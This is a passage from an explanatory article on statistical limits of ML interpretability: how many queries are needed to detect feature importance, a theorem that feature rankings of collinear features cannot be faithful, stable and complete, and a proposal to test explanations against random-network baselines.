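They also calculated how many queries are enough to detect whether a feature matters. Suppose the output never changes faster than a rate $L$, and we want to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of length $\delta$. A peak of height $\varepsilon$ must be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide at its base, so a random query lands on it with a probability of at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ if the whole peak is inside the range. After $n$ queries, the chance of having found it is

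$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries detect the change 92% of the time, with no false positives. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues show that roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect the change over 90% of the time.

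### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Querying a model can't settle which of two features matters more if another, equally good model would give the opposite answer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves a theorem about this situation. The theorem concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value, and not the attribution of a single output.

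The theorem applies to *collinear* features, which are strongly correlated with each other. It states that no ranking of them can be all of the following:

- faithful, meaning that it matches the importance of the features in the model
- stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model
- complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order, without ties

A feature ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, which is known as the *Rashomon property*. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the credits add up. Suppose a dataset gives people's heights in both centimetres and inches. One model uses only the centimetres and another only the inches, and their predictions are identical. A faithful ranking puts centimetres first for one model and inches first for the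 other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can avoid contradicting either only by leaving the pair unordered.

Caraker and colleagues checked this four-line argument in the proof assistant Lean, along with a larger theory of 305 theorems. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but their results for particular kinds of model rest on further axioms. Translating the theory into Lean exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of those axioms.

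In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable feature rankings. Retraining a credit model with a different random seed could change the top factor from income to the debt-to-income ratio, which would change the reason a lender gives for refusing a loan. For gradient-boosted trees, which correct one another's errors in sequence, Caraker and colleagues derive that the feature chosen first is overweighted by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. This factor is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9.

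Their remedy, DASH, averages SHAP importance over many separately trained models and reports a tie when two features are interchangeable. They recommend at least 25 models, and give a formula for the number needed to order a particular pair:

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average gap between the two features and $\sigma$ is how much the gap varies between models. If $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, the formula gives 25 models.

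Averaging attributions across models is useful for deciding which features matter in a dataset, but less useful for explaining a decision that one deployed model has already made. If a dataset records height in both inches and centimetres and the deployed model used the value in inches, an average that gives both features equal credit is accurate for the set of models but wrong for the one that made the decision.

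### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against alternatives. The "dead salmons" in their title come from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

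The equivalent for a neural network is to run the same analysis on many copies with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. As few as 20 random networks are enough to get $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

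Méloux and colleagues applied this test to linear probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. A layer can fail this test and still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the token vectors and random layers pass it on. Control tasks randomize the labels instead of the network, which tests how much the probe can memorize.

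The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. For attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest measuring how well the scores correlate with the effects of real interventions. A perfectly accurate method would have equally high correlations on trained and random networks, so it would fail a test that requires it to do better on the trained one. Such a test can show that training produced a pattern, but not whether an attribution is accurate.

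They also ask researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. An explanation $e$ then has an average error of

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, more data of the same kind won't separate them, and researchers should report all of them.

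Suppose a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is on. Keeping only $A$ and setting $B$ to zero reproduces every output, and so does keeping only $B$. Both explanations contain one unit, so we can't choose between them by size, but interventions show that each is incomplete. If we force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the explanation with both units. We can choose these interventions because we know where the two routes are. In a large network, where the routes may change from one input to another, Méloux and colleagues regard finding the right interventions as an open problem.
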